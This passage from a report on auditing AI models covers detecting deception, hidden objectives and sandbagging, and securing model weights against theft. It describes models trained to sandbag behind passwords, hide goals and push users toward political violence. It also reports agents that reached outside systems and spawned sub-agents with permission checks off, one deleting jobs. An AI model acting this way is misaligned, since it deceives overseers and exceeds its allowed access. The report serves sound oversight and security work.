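More access and more data sometimes lowered performance. On the lies told under pressure, performance peaked when the auditor had the text and a summary of the token probabilities, then fell as hidden layers were added. When the auditor had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts lowered the average score on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028. This is probably because the detector partly learned traces of the instruction to deceive, and richer information let it fit those traces more closely. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on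 attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probe-based detection varies between models and transfers poorly to other types of deception.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reported a more favourable result for probes, comparing them with AI monitors that read the transcript and rate each step for suspicion. The probes detected sabotage effectively and caught deception that the model had not put into words. On one set of tasks, the probes scored every step, whereas the researchers gave the text-reading monitors only about a quarter of the steps to save money, and some of those monitors refused to rate steps or had the request blocked by their provider. Activations may therefore let an auditor check far more replies, even if they add little accuracy on each one.

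### A hidden objective, and how much the training data helped

Lie detection assumes that the auditor knows what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the auditor does not know. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who knew none of this to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a model, did not.

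This result is weak evidence for white-box access, though it is often cited as support. Only one of the four teams failed, and even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the failing team would be the API team. The other teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An auditor could find the objective by reading the data, without needing the activations.

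Both routes seem able to work. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective in that game, whereas asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Their own experiment better shows what the data can do alone. They fine-tuned models to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations and otherwise behaved normally.

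Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of a confession for the model to continue. Even when the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour, none of the 450 attempts on the three main models exposed it. When the auditor was told the politician's name, direct questions worked in 10% to 17% of attempts.

An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could find poisoned examples without being given the name. When one training example in eight was poisoned, the monitor gave its highest rating for concern to seven of 100 random examples, and five of those were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three, one of which was poisoned. These counts are small, and in the first case the monitor probably missed more than half of the poisoned examples. But a single poisoned example is enough to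 show an investigator where to look. Someone who planted a loyalty deliberately might still disguise the examples, or leave them out of the files given to the auditor. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, so their experiment supports giving auditors access to data but doesn't show how access to internals would have compared.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the hidden-objective game, suggests that even full access is far from sufficient. An AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42% without any additional access.

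These results don't show how much of the human teams' success came from the data. Measuring this would require several teams in each of four groups, with the weights, the data, both or neither. Until someone runs such a test, an auditor who is looking for a hidden aim and can have only the weights or the data has reason to choose the data if they suspect somebody planted the aim in fine-tuning. The data is less useful if the aim arose by accident, because there may be no single example that mentions it.

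### The sandbagging game

A model that underperforms on purpose, or "sandbags", is hard to catch from its outputs alone because its mistakes can look like a lack of ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on tests. The red team had trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak held back only on hacking exercises, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three models were harmless, though the red team had given two of them distracting habits: Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes slipped into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew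 was a copy of the small reference model that the blue team already knew was benign, with added layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models, including Yew, was sandbagging, and advised that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It then classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

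The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose deception scores were high across many tests and more consistent than any other model's. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team could not distinguish these false positives from real signs of deception, so it relied mainly on prompting. Charnock and colleagues expect expanded access, including more time, to reduce both false positives and missed dangers. In this game, the auditors had access to the activations but still accused every harmless model, largely because they did not know when to trust their readings.

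Fine-tuning was more useful. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a task, then tested it on the other tasks, though it had no time to do this with Yew. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Its confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, so it gave up a correct verdict. It had no time to try the method on hacking tasks, where the same training later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

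Training can raise a model's score by teaching it the task, so a jump in scores does not prove sandbagging. Training on one correct example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Such training also made most of the models nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always replied in the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it. The auditor still needs a correct solution to a similar task, which may be hard to get for the most dangerous abilities.

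The rules probably favoured internal methods, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box monitors but not white-box detectors. A password lock may also be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model chooses for its own reasons. The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, so it cannot give reliable detection rates.

### AuditBench

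Human auditors are scarce and can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

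| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated black-box auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. One of them, prefilling, means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. The other two get the model to write something other than its own reply, where its training to keep the secret may be less effective. In one case, models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers revealed this when made to write the user's messages, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another,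 and none of the white-box tools helped.

These tools are black-box only under a broad definition. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write half of the model's answer or remove the chat format, so an auditor has to ask for these functions. The gain also depended on the helper model, which supplied a wide range of prompts. Without it, the same three techniques scored about 35%, the same as chatting, and the investigator tended to use them badly or not at all.

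White-box tools raised audit success on some models and lowered it on others, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. When models had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate stayed at about 34% for those that learned from example conversations. When models had the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the two groups.

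Steering towards honesty hurt results the most, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator spent its time on those. In a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator did not connect these to the cheating. The autoencoders did help with a model sceptical of AI regulation, where success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, though prefilling and text continuation with the helper model both reached 15.

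These results compare specific tools, so they don't show the best that each kind of access could achieve. The helper model gave the black-box tools a variety of prompts, while the white-box tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts. If none of those 50 relates to the hidden behaviour, the activations may contain little trace of it. A stronger investigator might also make better use of noisy readings.

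An earlier experiment gave a similar ranking. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying knowing it. Prefilling the model's reply and having the model write the user's side of the conversation let a small AI auditor uncover the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Tools that read the internals helped consistently but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally.

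Black-box tools may lose some of their advantage if models learn to keep biases out of their written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models and asked an AI auditor to find them. The black-box auditor succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

Planted behaviours may also make access to internals look more useful than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which could make the model easier to audit than one whose fault developed more diffusely. Cywiński and colleagues saw a version of this problem in an earlier draft, where white-box tools did unrealistically well on one of two kinds of model trained without unrelated conversations mixed in. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is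 unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### Choosing access for the task

Access to internals is decisive when the outputs don't contain the answer. To check that a developer's responses come from the model it names, an auditor should ask to run the weights or, failing that, to see activations from the layers nearest the input. To detect lies that read like honest replies, an auditor can usually start with activations from one layer near the output, which a developer may be more willing to provide than the whole model. An auditor who suspects a hidden ability should prioritise fine-tuning over activations. A developer can allow fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights, and it may soon help uncover other hidden behaviours too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brought out such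 behaviours in controlled settings by training on a small, fixed set of examples, without knowing the trigger, but nobody has yet compared the method with other ways of auditing.

An auditor can use more queries in place of internals when the claim is about the model's outputs, as with a fairness gap. More queries can also reveal hidden behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, if the auditor varies the prompts widely and can use prefilling and raw text. A developer that refuses to share activations could offer these functions and a higher query limit instead. This would be a poor substitute when looking for a loyalty as narrow as the one Lamerton and Roger planted, because the auditor would have to guess both the politician and the circumstances in which the loyalty appears.

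More access made results worse when auditors trusted a tool outside the conditions it was built for, or dropped a good lead to follow a less reliable one. Auditors can reduce both risks by testing a lie detector on a kind of lie left out of its training, and by running every internal tool on a model known to be harmless. Recording a verdict before using the deeper access, and changing it only for a stated reason, also helps. Oak's case supports this practice, because the blue team gave up a correct suspicion without running the one test that would have confirmed it.

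## Why a safety audit must cover theft and unauthorised use of the model

Auditors test a model under conditions that the developer controls. The developer chooses the filters and the system prompt, decides who gets an account, and can switch the model off. Someone who steals a copy can run it without any of these controls, so a favourable finding about the product may be weak evidence that the stolen model is safe.

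### From a safe product to an unsafe copy

Many safeguards are separate from the model. A filter checks each prompt, a monitor looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, and the company can close an abuser's account. *Activating ASL3 protections*, from Anthropic, treats such measures against misuse separately from security controls, which aim to prevent theft of the weights. If those controls fail, a thief can run the weights on other computers without the filters, monitors or account bans.

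Two versions of one Anthropic model show how much can depend on this surrounding software. Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

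A stolen model still has the refusals it learned in training, but a thief can remove them with the same kind of fine-tuning that auditors use to bring out suppressed abilities. A clumsy attempt may damage the model's abilities, but the thief can keep a copy of the original weights and try again.

The developer also can't get the copy back. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the thief can pass further copies to others. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, someone posted them online as a public download. If a developer later discovers a new jailbreak, it can patch its hosted product for every user, but it can't patch the copies.

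Even a small chance of theft can therefore matter more than the failure rate an auditor measured. Suppose a product helps with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a copy stripped of its filters and refusals would help with 900 in 1,000. If the chance of theft is q, and the thief's requests would replace the public's, the expected rate of dangerous help is

(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.9

With q = 5%, this comes to about 4.6%, or 46 times the rate the auditor measured. The product's own failures would contribute more only if the chance of theft were below about one in 900. These numbers are invented, and a thief might send far fewer requests than the public does. But stealing a model takes effort, so a thief would probably plan to use it.

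Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. One such assumption is that only the developer has the weights, and an auditor who has not checked this should at least say so.

### The routes to unauthorised use

People can also make unauthorised use of a model without stealing its weights. The table compares the main routes by what the intruder gains and which safeguards still work.

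| Route | What the intruder gains | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A permanent copy | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them |
| Stolen or misused credentials | Use of the hosted model | Refusals, plus any filters and logging on that account; the developer can cancel the access |
| Insiders | Whatever their job lets them reach, possibly the weights | Internal monitoring and approval rules, until someone copies the weights |
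| Suppliers and contractors | Use of the model through the supplier's systems | Refusals, plus any filters on that channel; the developer can close it |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | Usage limits and account bans while the copier collects answers; none afterwards |
| AI agents exceeding their access | Whatever the agent can reach | Closed test environments, permission checks and monitoring, unless the agent gets round them |

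An intruder with a stolen password or API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) gets the same access to the model as the customer. The intruder also looks like the customer, so misuse is hard to spot from a single request. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. This is one of its reasons for moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. A stolen key with special permissions is more dangerous. For example, an intruder with the key of a trusted partner with access to Mythos 5 could use the model with the relevant safeguards already lifted.

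CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that bad actors could seek jobs there under false identities to reach proprietary information, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share it. Filters offer little protection against an employee who can read the weight files. Requiring a second person to approve such access may help, unless both people are compromised.

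**Suppliers and contractors.** Developers give outside firms access to their models for jobs such as writing and rating conversations for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

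An auditor who tested the public chatbot during those eleven months could have correctly reported that its filters worked. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its original assessment had not considered these platforms. It also conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

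**Distillation** copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. The new model usually gets only some of the original's abilities, but the developer's filters do not apply to it, and the copier can leave refusals out of the training examples.

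Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases passages of 50 to 500 tokens that an agent writes between tool calls. When Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use, they clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass, as quoted by ai.rud.is. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) reports that, in September, Anthropic said Chinese AI firms had tried to copy Claude's capabilities.

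An AI agent may also use access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

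Those systems belonged to other organisations, but an agent working inside a developer's network would start much closer to the weights. ai.rud.is describes an incident on an Anthropic computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion, so an agent that had just copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

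### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to find and fix flaws in their software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisal.

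The group started from the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds, also from Bloomberg's account, that the group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices. Those details had leaked when hackers broke into Mercor, a firm that supplies AI companies with training work. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor break-in to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had compromised. If this account is right, a fault in a tool that a supplier used helped outsiders reach one of the most tightly restricted models in the industry.

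The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware reports that it kept to simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. The day after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far found no compromise of its own systems.

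In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described what was probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's summary, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors who worked for firms that label training data. They had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models they did not need for their jobs. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

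The dates fit, since Bloomberg's story appeared exactly two weeks after the announcement. But neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the August findings to the forum group, and the two accounts of the break-in differ. Bloomberg's sources described a guessed location, while Anthropic described a key obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform, though an intruder might well need both.

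Anthropic was able to end the access in an hour and a half because the model had stayed on servers it controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off. But the biological filters did not cover this route, and Anthropic learned of the intrusion from a tip rather than from its own monitoring. An auditor who tested only the ordinary customer interface would have missed the problem, because the contractors came in through the vendors' environment.

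David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing it or losing a password, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That is much less certain, because a contractor's misuse of a hosted model is weak evidence that a foreign state could get in, let alone steal the weights.

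### RAND's five security levels

An auditor must specify which attackers a developer's protection should stop before judging whether it is good enough. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attack that the defences should be able to stop in most cases.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
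|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with general computer skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
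| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. An agency that would spend no more than $10 million to steal one model may spend $1 billion to steal another that it considers vital. A developer's defences can therefore become inadequate simply because it has trained a more valuable model. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

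An auditor can state the security level in the conclusion, for example "Safe as deployed, with the weights protected to SL3". Readers can then see that the finding might not hold if a foreign intelligence service tried to steal the weights.

### Where developers stood in 2026

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's policy has required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for models that cross certain capability thresholds. ASL-3, the standard Anthropic has applied to its strongest models since May 2025, calls for a high degree of protection against most attackers: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

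This list is close to SL3 but has a gap for insiders. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change therefore removed a skilled employee acting alone from the standard's scope.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably falls short of even this standard against the cloud companies that host its models. That depends partly on whether a "corporate espionage team" includes people at a cloud company who can physically reach the machines. An auditor would need to settle what the standard means before testing whether Anthropic meets it.

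In its August report, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard. The report lists ten controls on the weights, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's claim about itself, and its claim about competitors is even harder to verify. If both claims are right, no leading developer had reached SL4 by August 2026.

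Anthropic recommends a higher security standard to the industry than it claims to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Mowshowitz welcomes this but doubts that the policy will make Anthropic follow its own advice.

The company also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computers from several providers whose security varies and because attackers are improving faster than defences. As developers check customers more carefully and make distillation less rewarding, stealing the weights may also become more attractive by comparison. An auditor who sees a company restrict its public interface should therefore ask whether it has also improved the security of its stored weights.

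### The public record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Since then, contractors have used Mythos Preview without permission and agents have entered other organisations' systems, but there still appears to be no public confirmation that an outsider has broken in and taken a frontier model's weights.

However, people who received weights legitimately have leaked them. This happened with LLaMA, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models.

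The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A thief can copy a file without disturbing it, and an intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. The company may not know about a theft, or may know and not disclose it. Anthropic discovered both the contractor case and the deleted jobs through something other than its monitoring. An auditor should ask what evidence a past theft would have left, and whether the company kept the records that would show it.

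### Whether open models make theft unimportant

Several developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones. If a thief could get something nearly as good for free by waiting, strong security might protect the developer's profits more than the public. ai.rud.is hints at this in an aside that Mythos 5 is available by invitation only while equally capable open models, such as GLM 5.3, "roam free".

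The objection is mostly right for a closed model that an open one already matches, because theft would add little to what attackers can do. An auditor can test whether the two match by running the same dangerous tasks on both, after equal effort to fine-tune the open model and remove its refusals. Ordinary benchmark scores are not enough, because two models with similar averages may differ greatly in a particular dangerous skill.

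Stealing a newer model can give the thief a lead over open models. If open models take L months to catch up and the theft happens t months after training ends, the lead is L − t months. With L = 8 and t = 2, the lead is six months. It may be longer than public comparisons suggest, because developers keep stronger models that they have not released. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that the company has no plans to release it.

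Half a year can be valuable to both defenders and attackers. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anyone who stole the model in the same weeks could have searched for the same flaws to exploit them before Mozilla patched them. Developers restrict access to such models to give defenders a head start, which defenders lose if an attacker steals the model.

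### Whether strong security slows research too much

Researchers work with the weights every day, so almost any protection slows someone down, but the delays vary widely. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. If each login takes 20 seconds, an engineer loses less than three minutes in an eight-hour day. Waiting for a second person's approval to access the weights takes longer, and cutting research computers off from the internet would disrupt much of the work. Weak security also causes delays, as OpenAI found after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

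The objection is much stronger when applied to the protection needed to stop states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It concludes that threats from states exceed what any single company can handle, and that companies cannot justify some of the necessary measures commercially. A developer that paid for these measures on its own might fall behind a less careful competitor, and the most capable model would then be less well protected.

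Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to help by investing in security, sharing classified warnings and helping to vet staff. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority, ahead of every technical measure. Gekker and some of the other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from several of their recommendations. That is a reason to be careful with their case for more security testing, but Irregular has less to gain from a deterrence strategy.

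Until governments step in, a company may have to choose between training a model that it cannot protect from a determined state and letting a competitor train one first. An auditor can inform that choice by reporting which attackers the company's defences would stop and what a stolen copy could do. The company needs this information before training ends, because delaying the release would not protect existing weights from theft.

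## How to audit the security of model weights

To report which attackers a developer's defences would stop, an auditor needs a specific claim to test, a full list of what needs protecting, and evidence that each protection works. The auditor then has someone attack the system and measures how quickly the developer's staff notice and respond.

### Naming the attacker

Frontier developers' published policies commit them to protecting their weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as models become more capable, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That phrase is too vague to test, so the auditor and the developer should first agree on a particular attacker, such as the criminal syndicates and insiders of SL3 on RAND's scale, and on what access the attacker starts with. A criminal group on the open internet faces different defences from an engineer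 with a company laptop, and a developer may be able to stop one but not the other.

An audit report should state any exclusions next to the security claim they limit. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so a developer could pass an audit against it even if one of its own skilled engineers could steal the weights.

The auditor also has to define theft. A thief doesn't need an exact copy, so the auditor should show that nobody can remove enough data to rebuild a useful model, not just that nobody can remove the whole file. That amount may be a seventh of the file's size or less.

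### Finding every copy and everyone who can read it

A developer usually has many copies of a model, including checkpoints, backups, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and copies on each cloud provider's servers. Fine-tuned versions count as copies because they contain nearly everything in the original. Some customers may also host the model themselves, which is how one of Mistral's models leaked.

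The auditor should compare the developer's list of where the weights are stored with records kept for other purposes, such as storage bills and backup catalogues. The auditor can also follow one model from the end of training to its customers and write down every machine that held it. A program can search the company's storage for very large files, though it would miss weights that someone had split into small files.

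Unreleased models need particular attention. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies protect their most advanced internal models too weakly, given what those models can do. It adds that such a model could itself become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company.

The auditor next lists the people and programs that can read each copy of the weights. The official access list is only a starting point, because people who aren't on it may have indirect ways to gain access. Suppose it names 40 employees, but 25 administrators can add names to it and 300 engineers can change the program that loads the model. Up to 365 people might then be able to access the weights. The auditor should also ask who can restore a backup, because a restored copy may not have the same restrictions as the original.

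AI agents complicate this list because an agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. The auditor should check that each agent has its own identity in the logs and can't start other agents with wider permissions, which has happened on Anthropic's computing cluster. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission rules for agents as the third most important priority in AI security.

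### Ranking the evidence for each control

An auditor may get four kinds of evidence that a control works. The weakest is a written policy, which shows only what the company intends. Seeing the system's configuration is better, because it shows how the company has set up the system, at least on that day. Logs that the auditor samples show what happened over a longer period. The strongest evidence is usually that the control withstood an attack exercise.

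Written statements can be far from the facts. In hacking tests, Claude models were told they were offline when they were not. Cyber Daily reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have revealed the mistake.

For each rule, the table gives stronger evidence to look for than a policy, which alone would show only that the company had written the rule down.

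| Control | Configuration | Logs | Attack exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Every account that can read weights needs a physical security key | No logins by people who have left | Testers try to log in with a stolen password |
| Two-person approval | Nobody can approve their own request | Every read follows approval by a second person | An administrator tries to read weights alone |
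| Encryption at rest | The keys are stored apart from the files | Every use of a key has a known purpose | Testers try to read a copied backup |
| Encryption in use | Servers release keys only to approved software | The software passed its check each time | An administrator tries to read a running model's memory |
| Limits on outgoing data | Every exit has a cap, with a list of exceptions | Daily totals stay under the cap | Testers try to send out a dummy file |
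| Logging | Administrators can't edit or delete entries | No machine or period is missing | Testers try to act without leaving a record |
| Physical security | Doors, cameras and drives are on one inventory | Visits match the approved list | Testers try to carry out a marked drive |
| Suppliers | Each supplier can reach only what it needs | Supplier accounts do only the agreed work | Testers start from a supplier's account |

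Encryption at rest protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing the data inside a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrators should not be able to read. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. An auditor should check which of the developer's machines use it, because a single unprotected server may hold the whole model.

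Two-person approval can become a formality. If the logs show that the second person usually approves requests within five seconds, that person is probably not reading them.

Physical checks should extend beyond the data centre. In October 2026, police arrested a Saudi citizen accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room that one of the company's executives used, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. A thief could learn from a recorded meeting where the weights are and who has access to them.

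Sampling works poorly for access logs, because a single unapproved read may be enough to steal the weights. Suppose staff and programs read the weights 10,000 times in a year, and one read had no approval. An auditor who checks 300 entries at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The auditor would do better to have a program match all 10,000 reads against the approvals, and then sample the approvals to check whether the reasons make sense.

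The ranking has exceptions. If two junior testers fail to break in during one week, that is weak evidence that an SL3 attacker would fail too, and the auditor may learn more from a year of complete logs. The audit report should therefore state how skilled the testers were, how long they had and where they started.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Developers often answer questions about security by citing a general certificate or report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews whether the controls work. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually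 several months to a year.

Both cover basic practices that help protect weights, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. RAND describes many existing security frameworks as strong foundations for a security plan, which seems right. An auditor can use a recent Type 2 report to avoid repeating routine checks, but should ask for the full report, which lists the controls that failed.

The company chooses what each certificate covers, so a certificate for the customer chatbot may leave out the research computers that store the checkpoints. Neither certificate requires the company to show that it could withstand a specified attacker, such as a criminal syndicate or a foreign intelligence service, so a company could hold both and still be unable to stop an SL3 attacker. Neither requires the company to cap outgoing data based on the size of the model, or to check for weights hidden in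 the model's answers.

### How long it would take to send the weights out

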